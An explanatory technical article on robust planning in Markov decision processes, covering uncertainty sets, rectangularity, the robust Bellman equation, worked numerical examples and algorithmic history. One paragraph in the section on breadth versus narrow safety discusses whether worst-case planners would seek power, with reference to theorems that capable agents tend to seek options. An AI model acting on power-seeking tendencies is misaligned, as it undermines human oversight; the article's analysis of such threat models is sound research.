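# Robust and minimax planning over uncertain transition dynamics

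## The planning problem when the dynamics are uncertain

Robust planning is a method for choosing actions when the planner has an imperfect model of their effects. An ordinary planner treats its best model as correct and picks the plan with the highest expected payoff. A robust planner considers a set of models that fit what it knows, works out each plan's expected payoff under the model least favourable to that plan, and picks the plan with the highest such payoff. The method was developed in operations research. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace it to work by Satia and Lave in 1973, and credit two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, with its modern form. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, have since adopted it.

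### A model of sequential choice

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, and a transition kernel. The transition kernel is a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example with three states. The agent starts in $s_0$ and chooses between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Both actions can lead to a good state $G$, with reward 1, or a bad state $B$, with reward 0. The agent then returns to $s_0$ and chooses again. Action $a_1$ leads to $G$ with probability $p$ and to $B$ with probability $1-p$, and $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. The only unknown parameter in the transition kernel is $p$.

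A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here a policy that depends only on the current state is determined by one number $x$, the probability of choosing $a_1$ in $s_0$. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Because outcomes are random, planners compare policies by expected return, written $R(\pi, P)$ for policy $\pi$ and kernel $P$. A policy's value function gives its expected return from each starting state.

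In the example, let $q = xp + (1-x)(1-p)$ be the chance of reaching $G$ on each try. After one step the agent expects a reward of $q$, and after two it is back where it began, so the value of $s_0$ satisfies

$$v(s_0) = \gamma q + \gamma^2 v(s_0), \qquad \text{hence} \qquad v(s_0) = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about $4.74q$. If $p = 0.6$, always playing $a_1$ is worth 2.84 and always playing $a_2$ is worth 1.89, so an agent that knows $p$ can easily choose between them.

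### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Usually $p$ is unknown, so the planner estimates it from records. If $a_1$ led to $G$ in 12 of 20 trials, the estimate is 0.6. The nominal kernel is the table of these point estimates, and the obvious approach is to plan as if it were correct.

The trouble with this comes largely from choosing the action with the highest estimated value. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, give a minimal example with one state and two actions, both of which pay zero on average. The planner tries each action $n$ times and picks the one with the higher observed average. Neither average is biased, but the higher of the two is expected to be about 0.56 standard errors above zero. With three such actions, the figure is 0.85. All of this apparent gain is error, which arises because an optimiser tends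 to pick actions whose values happen to be overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that a decision maker who takes estimates at face value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased.

Mannor and colleagues also measured the effect using the records of a mail-order clothing company with 1.72 million customers. Their MDP had 64 states, summarising how recently and how often a customer had bought and at what prices, and at each mailing date the company chose whether to send a catalogue. They treated the model estimated from the full records as the truth. With a discount factor of 0.98 and samples of about 1.6 million observations, their estimates of the value of the company's existing policy had an average bias of 0.42%. When they used samples of the same size to compute an optimal policy, its predicted value exceeded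 its value on held-out data by about 6.3% of the true optimum. The data were equally good in both exercises, so the larger error came from optimising the policy on the estimated model.

The 6% exaggeration is modest, and the optimal policy computed from the full records was still worth about 17% more than the company's existing policy. Re-evaluating the chosen policy on fresh data removes the exaggeration, but it does not recover the better policy that the planner would have found with the true kernel. Mannor and colleagues had no remedy for that loss, which was around 1% in their larger samples.

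But a problem with 64 states, two actions and over a thousand observations for each feasible transition is an easy one. Many current systems plan inside a learned simulator of their environment, a "world model", with far more states than anyone could sample that densely. This can lead to what researchers call model exploitation, which *RENEW* (2026) describes as optimisation finding transitions that the learned model gets wrong and extracting high returns from them that do not appear in the real environment.

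*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two kernels as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. It proves that, for any large enough set of policies, two kernels that rank the policies differently are exploitable unless one of them makes every policy equally good. One such set is all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state. With that exception, a slightly wrong kernel cannot differ from the true one only by treating two policies as equal when one is better. Restricting attention to near-optimal policies does not rule out these reversals.

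This is weaker than the title may suggest. A reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny, and the planner may never come near it. The same paper bounds the size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two kernels give to any set of next states. Then no pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ under both kernels as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

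$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, an error of one percentage point, the worst possible reversal at an effective horizon of 11 is 1, out of a maximum return of 11. At an effective horizon of 100 it is almost 50, out of a maximum of 100. A model that is good enough for short plans can therefore be close to useless, in the worst case, for long ones.

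The one reassuring measurement is consistent with this. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that a planner's predicted and actual returns differed little on a simulated task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright. The paper's explanation is that the planner looked only a short way ahead and that replanning at every step may have compensated for errors in the model.

### Planning for the worst kernel

The robust approach replaces the nominal kernel by an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the set of all kernels that the planner treats as possible. Grand-Clément suggests as a simple version the set of kernels whose every entry lies within some margin of the estimate, with narrower margins for transitions that the planner has observed more often. An earlier work under the same title, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), builds the set as a confidence region, which contains the true kernel with a probability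 $1-\beta$ fixed in advance. The planner then solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R(\pi, P).$$

The inner minimum is the return that a policy guarantees no matter which kernel in the set is true. The robust value is the best such guarantee over policies.

In the three-state example, the planner might estimate $p = 0.6$ when anything from 0.3 to 0.9 is possible. Always playing $a_1$ guarantees only 1.42, the return at $p = 0.3$, and always playing $a_2$ guarantees 0.47, the return at $p = 0.9$. Tossing a fair coin each time to choose between the two actions gives an even chance of reaching $G$ for every $p$, and so guarantees 2.37. No other policy based only on the current state guarantees more. But if the estimate is right, the coin-toss policy returns 2.37, while the ordinary planner's policy would return 2.84.

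This problem is often described as a game in which the planner commits to a policy and then an imagined adversary, "nature", picks the kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ that makes the policy do worst. Nilim and El Ghaoui set the problem up this way in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. Nature represents the minimum in the formula and doesn't imply that the world is hostile, but describing the problem this way makes it clear that the answer depends on what nature may do. The coin toss worked because a single $p$ governs both actions, so any choice that hurts one helps the other. If nature could set the two actions' probabilities separately, within the same ranges, the coin toss would be worse than always playing $a_1$, and the robust value would fall to 1.42. Assumptions about which of nature's choices are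 separate are called rectangularity assumptions, and they also largely determine whether the answer can be computed.

Pessimism gives the planner a guarantee that if the true kernel is in $\mathcal{P}$, the policy's real expected return is at least the robust value. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a 95% confidence region, this lower bound holds with 95% probability however the planner chose the policy, because whether the region contains the true kernel does not depend on the policy. The selection effect that made the nominal plan's forecast unreliable therefore cannot invalidate this bound.

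However, the guarantee applies only to dynamics inside the set. It gives a lower bound on one policy's return but doesn't ensure that the planner has ranked policies correctly, a distinction that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes explicitly. A poorly chosen set can also make the bound too low to be useful. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that sets built from a separate interval for each entry, much like the simple version above, can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They prefer sets based on the likelihood of the observed data.

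### Risk and ambiguity

The example involves two kinds of uncertainty. An agent that knows $p = 0.6$ still cannot tell whether its next move will land it in $G$. An agent that knows only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9 does not know the odds either. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot be measured. Later writers mostly call the second kind ambiguity, which here means uncertainty to which the planner assigns no single probability distribution.

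Robust planning is pessimistic only about ambiguity, meaning uncertainty over which transition kernel is the true one. For any given kernel, a robust planner averages over good and bad outcomes exactly as an ordinary planner does, so it adds no penalty for risk when the probabilities are known.

A Bayesian planner avoids the distinction between risk and ambiguity by putting a probability distribution over kernels, which turns ambiguity back into risk, and maximising the overall average. Nilim and El Ghaoui object on practical grounds that the planner must then know the whole prior distribution over kernels. Another objection comes from how people choose. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) discusses situations in which many reasonable people choose in ways that fit no assignment of probabilities. In its best-known case, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and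 the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black has less than a one-in-three chance. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black has more than a one-in-three chance.

A worst-case planner prefers red to black because red guarantees a one-in-three chance of winning and black guarantees none. It also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" because the first guarantees a two-in-three chance and the second only one in three. People have long disputed whether this counts in favour of worst-case planning or against the people who choose that way, but it does at least show that the rule is coherent and that many people follow it.

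### Breadth or narrow safety

Some states lead to many others and some lead to few. Does planning for the worst-case transition kernel make an agent prefer states with many successors, which give it many places to go, or states with few, where little can happen to it?

Having many possible successors can plausibly make a state better or worse for a planner who is uncertain about the dynamics. A traveller in a port with ten ferry lines still has nine ways home when one line stops running, so someone who worries about cancellations should like the port. A boat adrift may wash up on any of ten coasts, and someone who plans for the worst will judge its position by the worst coast. An MDP diagram of either situation would show one state leading to ten others, so the number of successors alone does not determine whether the state is good or bad. As Mannor and colleagues note, errors in estimated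 transition probabilities also shrink as the number of observations grows relative to the number of feasible transitions. With equal amounts of data, a planner will therefore usually know less about a state with many successors, and a planner who sizes the uncertainty set by the data will use a larger set there.

Whether planning for the worst transition kernel makes an agent keep more or fewer options open matters for claims that capable agents tend to seek power. The best-known theorems behind those claims, by Alexander Turner and co-authors, concern agents that know the transition kernel. They show that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to head for states from which more futures are reachable. If an agent that plans for the worst kernel gives up some of those options for safety, the theorems do not apply to it as they stand. If it values the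 options even more, the case for expecting it to seek power is stronger than the theorems imply.

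## Rectangular uncertainty sets and the robust Bellman equation

In the three-state example, letting nature set the two actions' probabilities separately lowered the robust value from 2.37 to 1.42. Even so, planners usually need some such separation to compute a robust policy efficiently. With an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst kernel for a given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every problem. Most work on robust planning therefore assumes that nature's choices in different states are independent.

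### What nature may choose separately

Call the kernel's distribution over next states for one state-action pair a row. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\Delta(\mathcal{S})$ the set of all distributions over states. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it has the form

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{sa}, \qquad \mathcal{P}_{sa} \subseteq \Delta(\mathcal{S}).$$

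Nature can then pick any row in $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ for the pair $(s,a)$, whatever it picks for other pairs. Usually $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ contains every distribution within some distance of the nominal row. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s} \mathcal{P}_{s}, \qquad \mathcal{P}_{s} \subseteq \Delta(\mathcal{S})^{\mathcal{A}}.$$

Here nature picks all the transition rows of a state together, so its choice for one action may limit its choice for another action in the same state, but not its choices in other states.

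The name comes from the fact that, in a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the range of $y$ is the same for every $x$. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an equivalent test for s-rectangularity. A set is s-rectangular if, for any two kernels in it, every kernel that uses the rows of one in some states and the rows of the other in the rest is also in the set.

Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but not every s-rectangular set is sa-rectangular. In the three-state example, the set with a single unknown $p$ is s-rectangular because only the rows of $s_0$ are uncertain. It is not sa-rectangular, because fixing the row for $a_1$ also fixes the row for $a_2$.

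A more realistic s-rectangular set gives nature a budget in each state. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets of the form

$$\mathcal{P}_s = \Big\{ (p_{sa})_{a \in \mathcal{A}} : \sum_{a} d_a(p_{sa}, \bar p_{sa}) \le \kappa \Big\},$$

where $\bar p_{sa}$ is the nominal row and $d_a$ measures how far nature has moved from it. Nature can distort one action's row a lot or every row a little, but it cannot distort all of them to the limit. This makes the planner less pessimistic than an sa-rectangular set that allows the full distortion for every action, and Ho and colleagues note that it typically leads to better policies when the set comes from data.

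The two kinds of set also differ in what nature observes before it chooses the transition probabilities. In *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) describe an sa-rectangular set as allowing nature to choose after it observes the agent's action, and an s-rectangular set as describing a weaker nature that must commit before it observes the action. Nature knows the policy in both cases, but if the policy is randomized, only the nature of an sa-rectangular set sees which action was drawn.

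### Working out the worst case one state at a time

For a known kernel, the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s') \big[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \big].$$

The value of a state is the reward for the next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads, averaged over next states, for the best action. The equation replaces a search over whole policies with a small problem in each state. The robust version for an sa-rectangular set inserts a minimum:

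$$v(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s') \big[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \big].$$

For an s-rectangular set, the agent chooses a probability $x(a)$ for each action before nature picks the rows:

$$v(s) = \max_{x \in \Delta(\mathcal{A})} \; \min_{(p_a) \in \mathcal{P}_{s}} \; \sum_{a} x(a) \sum_{s'} p_a(s') \big[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \big].$$

It isn't obvious that equations with a separate minimum for each state give the robust value, which involves a single minimum over entire kernels.

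Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the two agree for sa-rectangular sets, starting with problems that end after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and follows a given policy that picks action $a$. Its expected return is

$$\sum_{s'} p(s') \big[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma W(s') \big],$$

where $p$ is the row that nature picks now and $W(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$ onwards, which depends on the rows nature picks later. Because probabilities are never negative, lowering any $W(s')$ can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. So whatever $p$ is, nature wants each $W(s')$ as low as possible. Rectangularity lets it achieve all of these minima together, since making things bad after one next state uses up nothing that it needs after another, and its choice of $p$ does not restrict its later choices either. Nature can therefore settle the later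 rows first and then choose $p$ against the resulting worst-case values. Working backwards from the last step gives the robust Bellman equation.

The argument fails if the uncertainty set links different states. The worst future from one next state might require an unknown parameter to be 0.3, and the worst future from another might require 0.9. The parameter can't take both values, so minimising separately in each state would produce a kernel outside the set.

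In a problem without an end, the agent may return to the same state many times, and Iyengar's proof lets nature pick a new row from $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ on every visit. Iyengar shows that for a stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the worst case is the same as if the dynamics were fixed but unknown. Nature faces the same problem on every visit against such a policy, so it has a worst response that picks the same row each time.

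### One backup by hand

A backup is a single evaluation of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at one state. Suppose an action can lead to three states with values 10, 6 and 2 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal expectation is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 2 = 7.2.$$

Now let nature choose any distribution over these three states within a total-variation distance of 0.1 of the nominal one. Total-variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, so a radius of 0.1 means that nature can move at most 0.1 of probability from some states to others. Each unit of probability does the most damage if it moves from the best state to the worst. Nature therefore picks 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expectation falls to

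$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 6.4.$$

The loss is 0.8, the radius times the gap between the best and worst values. With an immediate reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the robust backup for this action is $1 + 0.9 \times 6.4 = 6.76$, compared with 7.48 for the nominal backup.

As the radius grows, nature keeps taking probability from the best state until that state has none left, at a radius of 0.5, where the expectation is 3.2. Nature then takes from the middle state, which lowers the expectation half as much per unit, and at a radius of 0.8 or more the expectation is 2. Ho and colleagues (2018) call the states that lose probability donors and the states that gain it receivers. They prove that for this distance the lowest-valued state is always the only receiver, so an algorithm can find the worst case just by sorting the next states by value and taking probability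 from the highest first.

At a fixed radius, a robust agent does not avoid a state merely because it has many successors. In this calculation, splitting the middle state into ten states worth 6 each would leave the answer at 6.4. Adding one successor worth −10, even with a nominal probability close to zero, would lower it to about 5.2. Nature exploits the spread of the values, so extra successors do harm only if they widen that spread or if the planner uses a larger radius because of them.

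The worst case also depends on which states may receive probability. The general definition of a rectangular set lets nature send the agent to any state that $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ does not rule out, but many models restrict nature to a list of possible successors. Without such a list, a single disastrous state anywhere lowers the worst case of every action whose row is uncertain.

The robust backup can change which action looks best. Suppose another action leads to states worth 8, 7 and 6 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Its nominal expectation is 7.0, so an ordinary planner would prefer the earlier action, whose expectation is 7.2. At a radius of 0.1, the new action's worst-case value is 6.8, compared with 6.4 for the earlier one, so a robust planner would choose the new action.

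### Contraction and value iteration

The unknown values appear on both sides of the equations, so a planner still has to solve for them. Let $T$ be the robust Bellman operator, which takes a guess $v$ for the values of all states and returns the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation evaluated at $v$. A solution is a guess that $T$ leaves unchanged.

$T$ always has exactly one such fixed point because it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. For any action and any row $p$, the two weighted averages of next-state values differ by at most $d$, and discounting reduces this to $\gamma d$. If two sets of numbers match up so that no pair differs by more than $\gamma d$, then their minima differ by at most $\gamma d$, and the same is true of their maxima. So neither nature's minimum nor the agent's maximum can widen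 the gap, and

$$\max_s |Tu(s) - Tv(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \, \max_s |u(s) - v(s)|.$$

An operator with this property is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has a unique fixed point, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess.

Robust value iteration starts with any values, say zero everywhere, performs a robust backup in every state, and repeats with the results. In the three-state example with separate ranges for the two actions, the value of $s_0$ is 0.27 after two rounds, 0.49 after four and 0.67 after six, and it converges to 1.42. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds are enough to cut the error to a hundredth of its starting size. At $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 rounds.

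The planner can stop once a round changes no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, because the values at the start of that round are then within $\varepsilon$ of the fixed point. In each state, the agent plays whatever attains the maximum in the backup. Grand-Clément shows that the resulting policy guarantees a return within $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the robust value. This bound is 0.18 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so a small error in the values can cause a noticeably larger loss in return when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

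An alternative is robust policy iteration. The planner computes a policy's worst-case values, changes the policy in each state to the choice that maximizes the robust backup under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Computing the worst-case values of a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP in which nature is the planner, its "actions" in state $s$ are the elements of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. Nature can choose separately in each state, as an ordinary planner can, and Grand-Clément attributes the tractability of rectangular problems to this symmetry.

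The contraction argument doesn't use rectangularity, so $T$ still has a fixed point when the uncertainty set links different states, and value iteration converges to it with no sign of error. But this fixed point is the value of a different problem, in which nature can choose each state's rows independently, because $T$ treats them separately. At best, it is a lower bound on what the agent can guarantee. The same happens when the set links actions within a state. In the example with a single $p$, the sa-rectangular equation gives 1.42, although the agent can guarantee 2.37.

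Grand-Clément proves that a closed, convex uncertainty set (convex sets contain every average of their members) must be s-rectangular for the fixed point to equal the robust value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the equality can also hold for some sets that are not rectangular. Grand-Clément also proves that a convex set guarantees a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution at once if and only if the set is s-rectangular.

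### When the agent should randomise

With an sa-rectangular set, the agent never needs to randomise. Let $m_a$ be the worst-case value of action $a$ in the backup. If the agent plays each action with probability $x(a)$, nature can lower the value of every action $a$ to $m_a$ at once, so the mixture has worst-case value $\sum_a x(a)\,m_a$. An average can't exceed its largest term, so always playing the action with the highest $m_a$ is at least as good. The resulting policy is stationary and deterministic, and the argument holds whether or not the set is convex.

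With an s-rectangular set, randomising between actions can raise the guaranteed value. Suppose two actions, $a$ and $b$, lead to the same three states, which have values 10, 6 and 2. The nominal probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for $a$ and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for $b$, so the actions are worth 7.2 and 6.4. Nature can shift a total of 0.2 of probability within the two distributions, split between them in any way.

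If the agent always plays $a$, nature uses the whole budget on that row, and the agent gets $7.2 - 0.2 \times 8 = 5.6$. If it always plays $b$, it gets 4.8. If it tosses a fair coin, the nominal average is 6.8, and any probability nature moves affects the agent only half the time. The loss is therefore 0.8 however nature divides its budget, and the agent gets 6.0. The agent gains by sometimes playing an action that is worse under the nominal kernel, because nature cannot concentrate its budget on the action the agent will use.

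Grand-Clément shows that, with a convex s-rectangular set, the agent needs to mix at most $k+1$ actions in a state whose uncertainty has $k$ independent parameters. If the only unknown is $p$, two actions are enough.

For closed, convex, s-rectangular uncertainty sets, the highest return the agent can guarantee by committing to a policy first equals the lowest return to which nature can limit the agent by committing to a transition kernel first.

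In the example, a nature that moves first would put 0.15 of its budget on $a$ and 0.05 on $b$. Both actions are then worth 6.0, which is the best the agent can do. The minimax equality implies that there is a kernel $P^*$ for which the robust policy is optimal in the ordinary sense, so an ordinary agent who believed $P^*$ could reasonably act the same way. But $P^*$ depends on the rewards, so two robust agents with the same uncertainty set and different goals may act as if they had different beliefs. Knowing $P^*$ also isn't always enough to recover the robust policy. In the example, an ordinary planner who believed $P^*$ would be indifferent between $a$ and $b$ and might always play $a$, which guarantees only 5.6.

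The same equality implies that the agent cannot guarantee more by learning from experience. Nature can fix $P^*$, and no policy, even one that uses the full history, earns more than the robust value against $P^*$. Iyengar remarks that stationary policies are not optimal against a nature that must keep the same kernel throughout, but the later theory contradicts this for the worst-case guarantee. A learning agent may still do better than a stationary one when the true kernel is milder than $P^*$.

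Convexity is essential to this result for s-rectangular sets. Suppose that in the three-state example $p$ is either 0 or 1. The agent can toss a coin to choose an action on its first try, infer $p$ from the state it lands in, and reach $G$ on every later try. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this guarantees 4.29, while no stationary policy guarantees more than 2.37. If $p$ can be any value between 0 and 1, nature can set it to 0.5. The two actions then have identical effects, so experience can't help the agent choose between them, and the best guarantee is 2.37 with or without memory.

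### The same problem as a game

The robust problem closely resembles a stochastic game, a model Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In such a game, two players with opposed interests move through a set of states, and their actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. In robust planning, the agent is one player and nature is the other.

An sa-rectangular problem corresponds to a game in which the agent and nature take turns. At state $s$ the agent picks an action $a$, which moves the game to an intermediate position $(s,a)$. Nature then picks a row from $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, and the next state is drawn from that row. Each step of the original problem now takes two moves, so each move carries a discount of $\sqrt{\gamma}$, with the payoffs rescaled to match. Each player sees everything the other has done so far, so neither gains by randomizing, which is another way to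 see why a deterministic policy is enough.

A convex s-rectangular problem corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves. At state $s$, the agent picks an action and nature picks an element of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and neither sees the other's choice first. Rock-paper-scissors has this form, and an opponent who knows that a player always plays rock can win every round.

The robust problem is not exactly a stochastic game, because players in a stochastic game may remember the full history and randomise, whereas nature in the robust problem picks one kernel at the start. Grand-Clément explains why this difference doesn't matter when rewards are discounted. Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position, so neither gains from memory. Nature also doesn't need to randomise in the turn-based game. In the simultaneous game, randomising over several sets of rows has the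 same effect as using their average, which a convex set already contains.

The connection lets researchers apply results from game theory to robust planning. Game theorists have studied long-run average payoffs since the late 1950s, while researchers on robust MDPs took them up only recently. Grand-Clément uses the game results to show that some stationary deterministic policy is also optimal for the long-run average reward if nature has finitely many rows to choose from for each state-action pair.

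### From Satia and Lave to the 2026 algorithms

Satia and Lave noticed the resemblance to Shapley's games in their 1973 paper. Their uncertainty sets were what researchers now call sa-rectangular, though they did not isolate that property. They also proposed an iterative procedure for finding a policy's worst-case value but, as Iyengar observes, did not show that it converges.

The modern theory grew out of two technical reports from 2002, published in final form in 2005. Nilim and El Ghaoui wrote a robust version of the Bellman equation for an aircraft routing problem, built uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions, and showed how to compute the backups efficiently. Iyengar credits them with those computational results but objects that their report did not prove that the equation's solution is the robust value. His own proof relies on rectangularity, an idea he took from the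 economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who had used it to study decisions by people with several possible priors. He showed that for suitable sets the robust backup takes only modestly more computation than the ordinary one, typically by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

The extension to s-rectangular sets came later. Le Tallec studied them in a 2007 thesis, calling them "state-rectangular", and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem gave them their current name in 2013. According to Ho and colleagues, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem also showed that for general uncertainty sets the problem is NP-hard and every optimal policy may need both randomness and memory. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem computed s-rectangular backups with commercial optimisation software, which was practical mainly for small problems.

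Much of the later work has tried to make each backup faster. A general-purpose linear programming solver can take time that grows with the cube of the number of states, and value iteration needs a backup for every state in every round. The 2018 algorithms of Ho and colleagues handle sets based on the $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities, or twice the total-variation distance. Their computing time grows as $SA \log S$ for sa-rectangular sets and $SA\log(SA)$ for s-rectangular sets, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. On small instances the algorithms ran more than 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, and the gap widened with problem size.

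Their method for s-rectangular sets uses bisection and relies on the fact that the value is the same if nature moves first. In that case, nature chooses the transition probabilities to make the value of the agent's best action as low as possible. For a trial level $u$, the algorithm finds the smallest change to each action's transition row that lowers the action's value to $u$, then adds up the sizes of these changes. If the total is within the budget, nature can bring the best action's value down to $u$ or lower, so the algorithm tries a lower level. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. In the example with $a$ and $b$, lowering both actions to 6.0 requires a total change of $0.15 + 0.05$, which is exactly the budget of 0.2.

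Ho and colleagues (2026) extend fast backups to a wider family of s-rectangular sets, including ones based on Euclidean distance and several measures from information theory. They reduce each backup to a few simpler problems of finding a distribution close to the nominal row. They report that, with these methods, s-rectangular robust MDPs are often only a logarithmic factor slower to solve than ordinary MDPs. For these sets, computing time is therefore no longer much of a reason to prefer the more pessimistic sa-rectangular model.

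Fast backups leave open how many steps a planner needs to reach an exact answer. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, address this for sa-rectangular sets with a fixed discount factor. They prove that robust policy iteration stops after a number of rounds at most proportional to

$$SA\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log\gamma},$$

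whatever the shape of the sets $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, provided they are closed. The proof shows that after every $\log(1-\gamma)/\log\gamma$ rounds or so, the algorithm permanently discards at least one bad action in some state, and there are only $SA$ pairs of a state and an action to discard. The number of rounds per discarded action is about 22 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 458 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound weakens quickly for agents that look far ahead.

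Each round also requires the worst-case values of the current policy, and how hard these are to compute exactly depends on the distance that defines the set. Asadi and colleagues give a strongly polynomial algorithm for $L_1$ sets and for $L_\infty$ sets, which limit the largest change in any single probability. The number of arithmetic operations it needs depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. Another 2026 paper had already established this for $L_\infty$ sets, with a weaker bound, but the result for $L_1$ sets is new. For both kinds of set, the region of allowed rows can have exponentially many corners, so Asadi and colleagues had to avoid going through them one by one in their proof.

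For Euclidean distance, solving the problem exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number. The sum and the whole number can be extremely close, and since 1976 nobody has found a polynomial-time method for comparing them. Value iteration can still approximate the answer as closely as the planner likes, which is enough for most applications. In some s-rectangular problems, a computer could not write out the exact policy in decimals. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of one half, in which the agent must play one action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73.

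In practice, policy iteration takes far fewer rounds than its worst-case bound. Asadi and colleagues ran it with exact arithmetic on problems with up to 256 states. On four standard benchmarks, including a grid world and an inventory problem, it stopped within a few dozen rounds, and the number of rounds grew very slowly with the number of states. The number of rounds grew in proportion to the size of the problem only on a long chain of states that they had designed to be difficult.

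## Uncertainty linked across states and over time

A rectangular uncertainty set allows the transitions out of every state to be as bad as possible at once. This is too pessimistic when the errors in several states depend on one unknown factor, because the factor's most harmful value in one state may help in another.

Suppose a courier starts on the west or the east shore of a lake, each with probability one half, and has to deliver a parcel to the opposite shore. A boat from the west arrives on time with probability $p$ and a boat from the east with probability $1-p$, since the wind that speeds up one crossing slows down the other. The reward for taking the boat is 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late. The courier can also take the road, for a guaranteed reward of 0.4 from either shore. The courier knows only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

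| Plan | Guarantee with one shared $p$ | Guarantee if nature treats the shores separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always sail | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Sail only from the west | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Sail only from the east | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always take the road | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a shared $p$, always sailing is worth the average of $p$ and $1-p$, which is 0.5 for every $p$. The last column uses the rectangular extension of the set, which is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The extension allows a success rate of 0.3 from the west and 0.1 from the east, although no single $p$ could produce both. A planner who uses it takes the road and gives up 0.1 of guaranteed return.

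The link helps because the wind affects the two crossings in opposite ways. If $p$ were the chance of arriving on time from both shores, the worst case would be 0.3 for both, whether the crossings shared one value of $p$ or each had its own.

### Why linked sets are hard to plan with

The robust Bellman equation minimises separately in each state, so it gives 0.4 for the courier's problem instead of 0.5. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that finding the true worst case is NP-hard in general, using a proof adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors. The proof relies on the classic hard problem of deciding whether a round trip can visit each of $n$ places, joined by one-way roads, exactly once.

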